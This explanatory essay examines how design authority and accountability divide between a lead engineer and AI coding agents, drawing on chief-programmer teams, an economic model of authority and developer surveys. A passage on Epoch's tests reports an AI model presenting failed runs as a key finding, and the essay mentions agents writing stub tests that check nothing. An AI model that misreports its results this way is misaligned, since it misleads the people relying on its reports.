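# Who keeps design authority when a coding assistant can do every task

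## What a lead engineer and a coding assistant have to divide

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes, runs, tests or reviews code. Early assistants suggested the next line while a programmer typed. Current ones can take a written request, work for hours through a large body of existing code and return a finished feature. Programmers call an assistant an agent when it carries out a whole task by itself. Teams that use agents still have a lead engineer, who has the final say over the design of a system or a part of it. The lead engineer's job took shape when people wrote all the code, and agents can now do much of that job, so teams have to decide which parts a person should keep and why.

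### One change, from request to repair

Suppose an online shop has a payment service, a program that charges customers' cards and records each payment. It can't issue refunds, and the support staff ask for that feature.

Their one-line request leaves nearly everything open. It doesn't say whether staff may refund part of a payment, whether the shop returns the delivery charge, or how long after the sale a refund is allowed. An agent can do most of the groundwork. OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team*, a guide for engineering managers, describes agents that read a specification, compare it with the existing code, flag ambiguities, split the work into parts and estimate how hard each will be. They can also trace which other services the feature touches, which used to take hours or days. So the shop could have its list of open questions almost at once, but it would still need answers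 to them.

The next step is the design, and at least two designs would work. In one, the service edits the payment record, so an $80 payment with a $30 refund becomes a $50 payment. In the other, the payment record never changes, and the refund is a separate entry of minus $30 linked to it. Editing the record is quicker to build. Separate entries leave a history that an accountant can follow, but they require some extra work in every program that uses the balance. An agent can prototype both within hours and recommend one. It can also just build one, and the team may not notice that there was a choice.

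Once someone has settled the design, writing the code is the step that needs the least human work. In a single run, an agent can write the database change, the refund function, the support-screen button and the documentation, fixing errors as they appear.

The assistant also writes tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with what should happen. An agent will often think of cases that a developer forgot, such as a refund to a card that the customer has since cancelled. Agents can also try out the finished screen. OpenAI lists checking that all the features of a website work among the uses of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models. OpenAI's guide for managers recommends more caution with tests that agents write. It advises teams to have the agent write them in a separate session from the feature and to confirm that they fail before the feature exists. Engineers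 should also look for stubs, which are tests that pass without testing anything.

The agent now submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the team's shared code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposal before it can be merged, or accepted into the shared code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which reviewers comment on particular lines and the author revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change.

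An agent can be the reviewer. Say a customer has paid $80, and two support workers each click a $50 refund in the same second. Each request checks that the $80 is still available, both pass, and the shop refunds $100. Programmers call this a race condition. OpenAI says the company Sansan uses the Codex agent to look for this kind of fault because people often overlook it.

Merging code takes no skill, so an agent with the right permission can do it. Some companies allow that, but OpenAI's guide reserves the final review and the merge for engineers.

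A week after release, the bank's computers respond slowly one evening. The payment service treats the delay as a failure and sends its refunds again, so forty customers are refunded twice. An agent with access to the code and the logs, which record what the system did, can trace the double refunds to the repeated request and propose a fix in another pull request. Whether the shop should ask those customers for its money back can't be decided from the code and logs alone.

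### Design authority, accountability and error-catching

An agent can take part in all of these steps and do several alone, so a list of steps is a poor guide to what the lead should keep. It helps more to ask who holds each of three things that run through every step.

Design authority is the right to decide what a system is for, how it is divided into parts and how those parts connect, and to reject work that departs from those decisions. In a shop's software, for example, whoever has design authority can rule that payment records must never change, and can then reject a pull request that edits them even if it passes every test.

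Accountability is the duty of a named person to explain a change, defend it and bear the consequences if it fails. When the double refunds are discovered, the finance director will want a person to answer for them, even if the agent wrote the code.

Error-catching means finding faults, ideally before they reach customers. It is labour, so a team can split it among any number of people and programs, and buy more of it.

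One party can hold one of these without the others. The reviewing agent that spots the race condition has no say over whether the shop allows partial refunds, and it loses nothing if it misses the next fault. A chief architect can impose the rule about separate entries on the payment team without reading the refund code or getting a call when it breaks. The least comfortable case is the engineer whose name is on the pull request when one agent has chosen the design and written the code, and a second agent has reviewed it. That engineer is accountable but holds none of the others. A team will arrive at this arrangement, even without planning it, if it hands over each task as soon as an agent does it faster and leaves the engineer's name on the pull request.

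### What assistants can do at the end of 2026

How much work a team can delegate to agents depends on how often they succeed. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found in August 2025 that leading models could do 2 hours and 17 minutes of continuous work with about a 50% chance of a correct result. That length was doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach roughly eleven hours by December 2026, and the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

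Figures from inside a company are lower and vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents perform on its own staff's research tasks. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, takes the low figure as a sign that agents still struggle with core software engineering. An agent would probably do better at adding refunds to a shop, which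 is a more ordinary job, but both kinds of code must handle many requests at once, and mistakes in either reach customers directly.

These percentages count only tasks that agents finished unaided, so they exclude any task on which a researcher stepped in even once to correct the course. Fortune (2026), reporting on figures that OpenAI published in September, said that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. That number may be more useful to a team lead, because it covers work that agents can complete when someone is there to notice them going in the wrong direction.

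The research group Epoch AI set a harder test, giving models work that its own staff do and holding them to the same standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at one job, analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, where a good employee would have tried something, disliked it and started again. They also had trouble identifying important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

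Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count a score of 65% as a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work with such a score had a person submitted it. The two leading models reached the same average in an earlier round in October, which gave six models eleven tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. In one case described by Hong, Burnham and Bye, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. An agent in the shop would make a similar mistake if it gave the bank one second to respond, saw a fifth of refunds fail, and reported that the bank was unreliable. The code would run and the report would read well, so only someone who asked whether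 the result made sense would catch the mistake.

Epoch's result doesn't contradict the results on long software tasks, because much of Epoch's work is graphic design, planning research and drafting articles, and it is judged partly by Epoch's own taste. Claude Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart that another office might have printed. Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding, than on tasks that call for judgment. In the refund example, the request and the design are not clearly defined, but nearly everything after them is. That isn't a reliable place to divide the work between the lead and the assistant, though, because agents can also fail at plain programming when it is hard enough, as the 25% for serving code shows.

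It is also getting harder for a lead engineer to identify the tasks that the assistant does badly and keep those. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He says important gaps remain, but they are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors.

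### If the assistant were better at every task

Any such list would also keep shrinking. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff have since partly automated that step in their daily work. If every task goes the same way, dividing the work by who does it better would leave the lead with nothing, and the shop would still have to settle who decides about refunds.

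An agent may know consumer law better than anyone at the shop and may forecast more accurately what each delivery-charge policy would cost. Somebody still has to say how much money the owners are willing to lose to keep customers happy, and the lead has to turn the answer into a design. A good enough agent might predict what the owners want without asking, and teams already let it guess on small matters, such as the wording on the button. But a guess about what people want is right only if they would agree with it, so they need a way to find out what the agent assumed and to overrule it. An agent doesn't acquire the right to overrule them by being good at the work. OpenAI's practice is consistent with this. According to Fortune, its people still set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, whatever agents do in between.

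Developers already seem to face this question. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely used. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

The lead's time is the other constraint. The median developer in that survey spent six to ten hours a week on review. At half an hour per change, eight hours cover sixteen changes, and the number of pull requests is growing faster than people can read them. Economists use comparative advantage to explain why the weaker of two workers still has something useful to do: the stronger worker has limited time, so it makes sense to leave some jobs to the other. This argument is less reassuring for a lead engineer than it seems, because a company can buy more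 agent hours but can't add hours to the lead's week. Agent hours can still be expensive. Udinmwen reports top researchers running up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

The lead's time is therefore best spent where an agent's time can't substitute for it. An agent can search the refund code for race conditions at any time of day, so the lead's time is much better spent on decisions like making payment records permanent and unchangeable, which shapes every later change to the service. The lead's eight hours would be easy to allocate if design authority were the only responsibility. But the lead is also accountable for the refund change, and has to spend some of those hours reading it to be able to explain and defend it.

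## Chief-programmer teams: the design held by one person

IBM had its own shortage of senior engineers' time around 1970. F. Terry Baker described the problem in a 1972 article, included as an appendix to IBM's *Spacelab Software Development and Integration Concepts Study Report* (1973). Projects often relied on fairly junior programmers. The people who could have shown them a better way had usually moved two or three levels up into management and could no longer do detailed work on programs. Each junior programmer also did the clerical work for one part of the system, such as punching corrections onto cards and filing printouts.

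Harlan Mills, also at IBM, proposed a remedy in which a senior programmer would go back to designing and writing programs, with a small team supporting that person much as a surgical team supports a surgeon. He used the name "chief programmer teams" in the title of an unpublished report, *OS/360 Chief Programmer Teams* (Mills, 1969), and set out the principles in 1971.

### The New York Times project

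IBM tried the idea on a system for The New York Times that would let journalists search the newspaper's clippings from a terminal. They would pick index terms, narrow the search by date or type of article, read summaries, and call up photographs of full articles on the screen.

The permanent core of the team was a chief programmer, a backup programmer and a librarian. The chief was responsible for all technical development, wrote the most critical code, and specified and integrated the rest. The backup was also a senior programmer. The two designed the subsystems and their connections together, and each wrote one of the two main programs that updated the files. The backup also planned the tests and ran the project during a period when the chief was away.

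The librarian kept the official copy of the code. Programmers marked their changes on printed listings, and the librarian entered the changes, ran the programs and filed the results in binders that everyone could read. IBM first gave this job to a programming technician, then found that a secretary could do it after two weeks of training. The team also had a project manager, who handled the contract and administration, and a systems analyst, who designed and wrote several subsystems. Five more programmers joined for particular pieces of work.

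IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974), a guide for its customers, is more explicit about the chief's powers. The chief divides the program into modules, specifies how they connect, assigns some modules to other people and reviews their code. So the chief held design authority, answered for the technical result and did much of the work of catching errors.

The project took 132 person-months, of which the chief worked 24 and the backup 23. The chief spent half of that time writing and testing programs, and only three and a half months on management. The team produced 83,324 lines of code, about 5,000 of them in the most difficult category. That is roughly 35 lines per person per working day, counting everyone on the team and all work after requirements analysis.

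Baker reported no errors in the separate test of the file-maintenance programs, and none in the months of use that followed. Five weeks of testing on the rest of the system found some errors, which he described as small, mostly in the newest code, and not involving the system's basic logic. He didn't give a total. He concluded that teams working this way could probably double normal productivity.

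### Brooks's case for a single designer

Baker's case for the structure was mostly about efficiency. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's huge OS/360 operating system, thought the structure also produced better designs. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that a system's most important quality is conceptual integrity, meaning that all its parts follow one consistent set of design ideas. He would leave out even a good feature if it didn't fit those ideas.

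Suppose the online shop has settled on permanent payment records, with each refund as a separate entry. For a programmer adding price corrections, it may be simpler to edit the payment record. But then anyone who later needs to know what a customer paid has to remember which kinds of change edit the record and which add a separate entry. Neither programmer has made a mistake that a test would find. Brooks thought the only reliable way to prevent such inconsistencies was for the design to come from one mind, or from a very few people who agree.

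Brooks had learned this on OS/360. When the system needed detailed specifications, the manager of a ten-person architecture group said his people could write them well in ten months, three months over schedule. Another manager had 150 programmers who would otherwise be idle, and he promised they would finish on time. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late anyway, the specifications were worse, and he estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and nobody can know how the other choice would have turned out. But it is hard to leave a large supply of labour idle while a few people think, and a team with agents has a very large supply.

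Brooks expected readers to object that this creates an aristocracy of designers. He partly agreed, because a system needs someone to control its concepts if it is to have unity. But he denied that everyone else would be left with dull work. He defined architecture as what the user sees, and thought that working out how to build it well and cheaply took as much invention as designing it.

The other argument for a single designer is that the team needs fewer lines of communication. If ten equals all have to coordinate with one another, there are 45 links, one for each pair, or n(n−1)/2 for a team of n. If nine people deal only with a tenth, there are 9 links, or n−1.

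Zelkowitz, in *Perspectives on Software Engineering*, illustrates how coordination reduces output, using figures chosen for the example. The calculation assumes that a programmer working alone writes 5,000 lines a year and loses 250 of them for each colleague they must coordinate with. Five programmers who didn't need to coordinate would write 50,000 lines in two years. If all five had to coordinate with one another, each would lose 1,000 lines a year, and together they would write 40,000 in two years. At the same rates, ten programmers would write 27,500 lines a year if they all coordinated with one another, and 45,500 if they coordinated only through one member of the team. That person would lose the most output, writing 2,750 lines a year while each of the others wrote 4,750.

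Brooks filled out Mills's proposal into a team of ten, led by a "surgeon" who designs the program, writes it, tests it and documents it. The supporting roles are:

- a copilot, who shares in the thinking about the design
- an administrator, who handles money, people and office space
- an editor, who improves the surgeon's documentation
- two secretaries, one each for the administrator and the editor
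- a program clerk, who keeps the records and the official code, like Baker's librarian
- a toolsmith, who builds whatever special tools the surgeon wants
- a tester, who devises tests from the specification
- a language lawyer, who knows the obscure corners of the programming language.

For larger systems, Brooks proposed many such teams under one architect for the whole system. A project of 200 people would then have only about 20 designers to coordinate. At most 190 pairs of people would need to agree on the design, compared with 19,900 if all 200 had an equal say.

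The copilot is the closest thing in this scheme to a modern coding assistant, and some companies have since called theirs by the same name. Brooks's copilot knows all the code intimately and could do any part of the surgeon's job, but has less experience. The surgeon tries out ideas on the copilot, who looks into alternative designs and points out problems with the current one, but the surgeon may ignore the advice. The copilot may speak for the team in discussions with other teams and may write code, but isn't responsible for any of the code. The copilot must also be able to take over if the surgeon can't continue.

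IBM's experience led Baker to ask more of the backup in *Organizing for Structured Programming*, a later paper on the wider use of these methods at the company. He insisted that the backup be the chief's peer, since the backup might have to take over at any time, and called the backup an essential check on the chief. The chief could refuse a proposed backup, because the arrangement would be useless if the two couldn't speak openly.

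### Weinberg's egoless team

In 1971, Gerald Weinberg had proposed almost the opposite, which he called egoless programming. *The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* (Mantei, 1981) describes Weinberg's team as ten or fewer programmers who set goals by consensus and exchange code to look for errors. Leadership passes to whoever has the skills the work needs at the time. The code belongs to the team as a whole, according to the University of Waterloo's *CS430 Lecture 07 Slides*. A programmer who doesn't think of the code as their own should find it easier to hear that it has a fault.

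Mantei used psychologists' experiments on small groups to compare the two structures and a third that mixes them. In the mixed structure, a project leader divides the work among senior programmers, who each solve problems jointly with a few juniors. In the experiments, groups organized around one central person finished sooner, while groups without a centre sent about twice as many messages but made fewer errors. She based her recommendations on findings like these.

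| Task | Recommended structure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Chief programmer or mixed | Extra discussion only slows the work |
| Difficult | Egoless | Groups find more and better solutions than one person |
| Very large | Chief programmer or mixed | Too many people would have to cooperate |
| Long-running | Egoless | Higher morale keeps people from leaving |
| Hard to split into separate parts | Egoless | The parts need constant discussion |
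| Simple errors could be disastrous | Not a chief programmer | Centralized groups make more errors |
| Strict deadline | Chief programmer | Centralized groups finish sooner |
| Much contact with users | Egoless | A group learns what users need faster than its leader would |

A real project usually falls into several rows at once. The New York Times system was difficult, which favours Weinberg, but it was large and well defined and had a delivery date, which favours Mills. Mantei advised teams to weigh the features of the task against one another but had no formula for doing so. She acknowledged that most of the experiments used students working briefly on artificial problems, and that nobody had tested her recommendations on people developing software.

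Two of the findings she cites still matter here. People in a hierarchy tend to send good news upward, so a chief programmer may be the last to hear that the design isn't working. Groups also take bigger risks than individuals, partly because members share the blame for failure. An egoless team, though good at finding faults in the code, may therefore have nobody who feels answerable for an unrealistic deadline.

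The two camps disagreed less about catching errors than about design. Programmers on the New York Times project routinely read each other's code, and IBM later adopted some of Weinberg's ideas. In *The management of software engineering*, Mills (1980) credits Weinberg with the advice to criticize a design and not its author, and recommends peer inspection. A team can therefore share the search for errors while one person keeps the final say over the design.

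### How much one project can prove

Brooks thought the results of the New York Times project were phenomenally good, but he called the project a single, small-scale test. No second team built the same system in the ordinary way. Baker described the team as relatively experienced, so its members might have done well under any structure.

The project also introduced the team structure and the shared library together with two programming methods. The programmers used structured programming, which builds every program from a few simple patterns so that a person can read it from top to bottom. They also worked top-down, writing the controlling code first and testing it with stand-ins for the parts that didn't exist yet. Mantei pointed out that nobody can separate the effect of the team structure from the effects of the people and the methods.

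IBM's later figures suggest that the methods deserve much of the credit. Baker compared two similar pieces of support software for the American space programme, with largely the same staff and management. The Apollo version used none of the new methods, and its programmers produced 1,161 bytes of new code per person-month. The Skylab version used the library, structured programming and top-down development, and its programmers produced 3,756. Baker doesn't list chief-programmer teams among the techniques for either version. Experience from Apollo may explain part of the gain, but the programmers of the mission control software, who used the library and none of the other methods for both Apollo and Skylab, saw their output fall from 1,547 bytes to 841.

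The New York Times project shows that the structure can work. One designer, with one close partner, kept control of an 83,000-line system through six revisions of its specification while writing much of the code. It also shows that a well-prepared backup could run the project, but it can't show that a team of equals would have done worse.

### Why the structure became rare

Baker warned in 1972 that suitable chiefs might be hard to find, since the job called for managerial ability as well as technical creativity. Mantei cites the consultant Edward Yourdon, who thought chief-programmer teams were impractical because so few people could do the chief's job. He believed that most so-called chief-programmer teams had a leader who couldn't cope with all the communication.

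The other jobs were hard to fill too. People disliked being a backup because it sounded second-best, and a company with two programmers good enough to be chief would have been tempted to give each a separate project. The Waterloo slides also list frustration among the remaining programmers, who may feel like second-class citizens.

Chief-programmer teams were also limited in size. IBM's Federal Systems Division used them extensively on projects of up to about 100,000 lines, but Baker found that a chief and backup could hardly supervise a team of more than eight. Such a team would write perhaps 20,000 lines in its first year and 30,000 to 40,000 a year after that. Baker was also no longer sure how to divide the work between programmers and the librarian once programmers had their own terminals and could enter changes themselves.

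IBM also found other ways to get reliable results. In 1980 Mills described a four-year helicopter and ship system that took more than 200 person-years and arrived in 45 deliveries, all on time and under budget. He credited the division's improvement to mathematical discipline in design. These accounts of the decline come from managers, consultants and teachers, and none includes a count of the teams that tried the structure and gave it up. The Waterloo slides place most real teams somewhere between Mills's model and Weinberg's. The original form still survives in places. *Chief Programmer Teams Alive And Well in Academia* (Riehle, 2018) describes a university research group in which a doctoral student is the chief programmer for software that forms part of a dissertation.

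### A coding assistant in the supporting roles

Many of the obstacles to chief-programmer teams were about staffing, so AI might make the structure practical again. Some teams already have one lead directing many agents, though this arrangement could reproduce some roles in Brooks's team better than others.

The language lawyer is the easiest to replace. Brooks expected this expert to spend two or three days on a small study of technique, and an assistant can often answer the same kind of question in minutes. An assistant also makes a good toolsmith, because it can write small utilities for one lead that no company would have paid a person to build. Version-control software, which records every change to the code, has already taken over most of the program clerk's work. An assistant can do the secretaries' correspondence and filing, and the administrator's budgets and schedules. It is less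 useful when the administrator has to persuade another department to give up staff or money.

The editor and tester roles need more care when an assistant fills them. Brooks wanted the surgeon to draft the documentation, for the sake of clarity, and the editor to improve it. It is quicker to have the assistant write the draft and the lead edit it, but the draft may then describe what the code does and miss what the lead intended. The tester was partly an adversary, who worked from the specification to find cases the surgeon had overlooked. An agent that writes both the refund code and its tests may make the same wrong assumption in both.

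Baker's figures give a rough idea of the savings. The librarian and secretary worked 14.5 of the 132 person-months, so automating their work would have saved only 11%. The analyst and the five additional programmers worked 59.5 months. If agents had done all of that as well, the project would have needed 58 months of human work, less than half the original total. But the chief and the backup worked 47 of those 58 months, and companies couldn't find people for those two roles.

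The claim is right about labour but mostly wrong about the scarcity of chiefs. An assistant may widen the pool of possible chiefs a little, since a lead no longer needs to know every detail of a programming language. But the design still has to come from someone with the judgment to keep it consistent, and an assistant doesn't make such people more common. It does remove the morale problem, because nobody on the team has to be a second-class citizen.

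Agents may also make the chief's job harder. Baker limited the team to eight people because that was as many as a chief and backup could supervise, and agents can produce 20,000 lines far faster than eight people did in 1972. They could free the chief from the 12 months spent writing and testing programs, leaving more time for review. But Baker thought the chief understood the state of the project unusually well from working on it directly. A lead who stops programming to keep up with the agents' output loses some of that understanding and becomes more like the managers Mills wanted to bring back to programming.

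### What a human backup could do

Most of Brooks's description of the copilot fits a coding assistant. The assistant can read all the code, suggest alternatives and criticize the design. The lead is free to ignore its advice, and it isn't responsible for anything. But Brooks's copilot also insures the team against losing the lead, which an assistant can't do.

Suppose the shop's lead engineer falls ill on the evening the payment service sends refunds twice. The assistant can find the fault and explain why refunds are separate entries, but a person still has to decide whether to switch off refunds for the night and defend that decision in the morning. A human backup who had helped design the service could do that at once. Without one, the shop has to appoint someone who is new to the service.

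The assistant would make a newcomer's first week much easier than it would have been in 1972, when newcomers had binders of printouts, because it can answer questions about the code at any hour. But it can reliably explain why the lead rejected another design only if somebody recorded the reason. Otherwise it may offer a plausible guess, which a newcomer would struggle to distinguish from the real reason.

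A backup also has some standing as a colleague. IBM's 1974 guide gives the backup a part in supervising the team and dealing with management, so a backup who thought the chief was making a serious mistake could raise it with the project manager. A coding assistant may object just as clearly, but a lead who doesn't like the objection can close the session without anyone else hearing of it.

The longer-term loss is training. Baker expected every chief to prepare a successor, and IBM's guide says that working closely with senior programmers prepares less experienced ones to lead later teams. A company that gives both the junior jobs and the backup's job to agents saves the salaries but has to find its next chief elsewhere. To protect itself against losing its chief, it would have to pay a second person to work on the design long enough to take it over. The backup on the New York Times project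 worked on it for 23 months, one month less than the chief.

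## How design decisions pass to the assistant

The chief on the New York Times project had the final say over the design and, after a year of writing and testing the code, knew the system well enough to use that authority. A lead engineer who directs agents can keep the final say but lose that knowledge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to pass to a subordinate who is better informed, while the superior can hold formal authority for years.

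### Why an uninformed lead approves

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Each investigates separately and learns either everything about the projects or nothing. An informed subordinate recommends the project that suits the subordinate best. An informed superior overrules that recommendation if another project would be better for the superior. An uninformed superior approves it, because some projects are so harmful that picking one blind would be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it is sensible when the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly similar things.

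Suppose the agent in the online shop recommends editing the payment record whenever a customer gets a refund. A lead who has talked to the accountant will reject that at once, but one who hasn't will see a clear proposal that works, have nothing better to suggest, and approve it.

One line of algebra gives the lead's expected benefit, leaving out the cost of the effort spent on investigating:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B

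Here B is the value to the lead of the design they would choose with full knowledge, and a is the share of B they get from the assistant's preferred design. E is the chance that the lead is informed, and e is the chance that the assistant is. The lead gets B if they are informed, a·B if only the assistant is, and nothing if neither is, because then no project goes ahead.

Suppose a design is worth 100 points and the assistant always knows the facts (e = 1). If the assistant's choices are close to the lead's (a = 0.9), a lead who is informed 80% of the time (E = 0.8) can expect 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 98 points. If the lead gets busy and E falls to 0.2, the expected score drops to 20 + 0.8 × 90 = 92, a loss of only 6. With a = 0.6, the same fall in E lowers the expected score from 92 to 68, a loss of 24.

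The lead with 68 points can get back to 92 either by studying the system again until E is 0.8 or by bringing the assistant's choices closer to the lead's own, so that a rises to 0.9. Telling an assistant what you want is usually quicker than studying everything it does, which is the main argument for written plans and recorded decisions. But a lead who rarely looks at the assistant's work can't reliably tell whether a is 0.9 or 0.6.

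A better assistant also gives the lead less reason to check its work. Going from complete ignorance to complete knowledge is worth (1 − e·a)·B to the lead, which is 40 points when a = 0.6 and 10 when a = 0.9. A lead with other work to do will reasonably check a good assistant less, but will be in trouble if the assistant is worse than it seems.

Much of this applies to coding assistants. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent decisions among the factors that give subordinates more real authority, and a lead with several agents has both. But their two main reasons for handing over formal authority mostly disappear. The first is that a subordinate who expects the superior to interfere puts less effort into investigating, so the superior can gain by giving up the right to interfere. The second is that having the right to decide makes the job more attractive to the subordinate. An assistant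 doesn't read the code less carefully after the lead rejects its design, and it doesn't need an incentive to take the job. The lead gains mainly time by handing over a decision.

Human subordinates and assistants also depart from what the lead wants for different reasons. A subordinate may favour a project that helps their career or takes less work. An assistant has no career, and its design often differs from what the lead wanted because the request left something out. The lead can fix that by adding the missing information, which is easier than changing a colleague's ambitions.

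The model also assumes that the superior gets a recommendation to accept or reject, and that an uninformed superior always knows that they are uninformed. Both assumptions favor the lead, and neither is guaranteed to hold when an agent writes the code.

Even an uninformed superior doesn't have to approve everything. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who knows that one option would do harm, but not which one. That superior can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies facts that rule out the harmful option. The facts have to be "hard information", which the superior can verify at no cost. The shop's lead could refuse any refund design until the agent produced a sample month of accounts from it. An assurance that the design will be easy to maintain wouldn't count as hard information.

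### Design choices that arrive inside the code

Suppose the agent builds the refund feature without making any recommendations, and all the tests pass. The agent stores refund amounts in dollars with a decimal point, although the payment service uses whole cents. It adds a library, a package of other people's code, that resends any request the bank doesn't answer. It also writes a new function to calculate how much of a payment is still refundable, because it didn't find the existing one.

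A month later, three reports read refund amounts in dollars, so changing the format means changing the reports too. The library makes three attempts by default, so the shop now accepts the risk of refunding a customer twice. When the shop stops returning delivery charges, a programmer updates only one of the two functions, and the support screen and the customer's page then show different amounts. Nobody compared any of these choices with an alternative, but they are now part of the design.

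Later agents can make such choices more permanent by copying them. One developer told Newman and colleagues that a language model looks at bad old code and thinks "there's an existing pattern here. Let me do that pattern again". Another said that agents sometimes follow documented decisions more strictly than the team intended.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, describe agents selecting frameworks, setting up infrastructure and connecting services, often within seconds, and argue that almost nobody reviews these choices as architecture. Their paper also showed that prompt wording alone can produce differently structured systems for the same task, according to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026). That later study compared two architectures under four sets of instructions and found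 that the size of the effect depended on which architecture the agent was changing. Changing the instructions did not alter one of the architectures, but an AI reviewer considering which code belongs together did. So even if a lead words every request carefully, a reviewing agent can still decide part of the design.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) tested how a coding agent structures a program when nobody specifies the architecture. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 built the same application three times from a list of features alone, and three times with a short description of the architecture as well. Without the description, every feature worked, but the program was a flat set of request handlers sharing one data store. A judge scored it 5.08 overall, compared with 8.42 for the version built with the description. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, because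 the judge scored how well the code followed an architecture that the agent had never seen. The agent's choice of structure is more informative than the scores, because a lead who checked only the features would have found nothing wrong.

It is less clear how often this happens on working teams. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 39% of the developers who could compare said that code duplicating an existing function had become more common since AI-assisted authoring began, and 26% said it had become less common. The researchers treat that difference as a weak trend. 33% saw more code that breaks architectural or stylistic conventions, and 34% saw less.

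### Design discussion moves into code review

The same study found clearer changes in when people talk about design. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others at the same company, about 9% of those they emailed. They asked only a smaller group of 322, who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted authoring, how reviewing had changed.

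Of these, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees attributed the shift to AI tools removing many small faults before a person looks at the code, and to there being too many changes to read all of them line by line.

Design also comes up later now. In the survey, 44% of respondents agreed that authors discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. These figures come from the paper's table of results; the paper's text gives different figures, which the table lists for another question. Interviewees said that an agent can try out a design so quickly that authors often skip the discussion. One engineering manager encourages the team to put the design and the code in a single pull request.

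Aghion and Tirole describe a version of this arrangement, in which the subordinate starts work without approval and the superior can stop it later at some loss. The superior steps in only if the gain from a better project exceeds the loss from reversing the current one. Agents make reversal easy at first, because a lead who dislikes a design in the morning can have a different one by the afternoon. Reversal gets harder once other programs depend on the result. Reviewing the design and the code together is therefore reasonable for the refund button, but risky for the format of payment records.

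A reviewer who doesn't understand a design normally asks the author about it. In the survey, 24% of respondents said that at least about half the time, they met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change. Among those who compared this with the period before AI-assisted authoring, 49% said it happened more often and 26% said less often. One interviewee asked authors why they hadn't done something differently and got the answer "AI just did this and I left it like that."

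Written descriptions have improved, at least on the surface. 47% of respondents said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become less common, and 20% said more common. But interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often omit the reason for the change, which is what a lead most needs when judging a design.

The researchers also asked developers to pick the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen. The most common choice was self-review before submission (27%), followed by giving reviewers more context on the author's intent and decisions (26%), documenting unwritten knowledge about the code (19%), and having management encourage review (16%). Fewer developers had used or seen the strategy of giving more context than self-review (36% against 41%), so a slightly larger share of those who could choose it did so.

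All of these figures come from developers' own reports. Nobody counted design discussions before and after the company adopted AI, or measured whether code improved where developers explained their intent. Newman and colleagues warn that reported helpfulness does not demonstrate effectiveness. Respondents were also remembering how things used to be and judging other people's behaviour. The 44% is good evidence that many reviewers feel they hear about designs too late, but a lead can't use it to estimate how many decisions the team now makes without discussion.

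### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Programmers have long used the term technical debt for the future cost of shortcuts in code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system over time. Intent debt is the lack of written goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI systems need to change the system safely.

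Storey gives the example of a student team building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. But when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they hadn't written the reasons down.

In Aghion and Tirole's formula, cognitive debt lowers E, the chance that the lead is informed. Intent debt lowers a, because an assistant can't allow for a constraint nobody has told it about. Each debt also worsens the other, because newcomers can't learn a system's purpose from documents that omit it, and people who don't understand a system can't write better documents.

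Cognitive debt is hard for the people who have it to notice. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave on what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI system's output with very little scrutiny and become more confident even when the system is wrong. Unlike the uninformed superior in the economists' model, a lead in that state doesn't know that there is something to find out. Storey suggests watching for indirect signs, such as developers avoiding certain parts of the code or getting unexpected results from a change.

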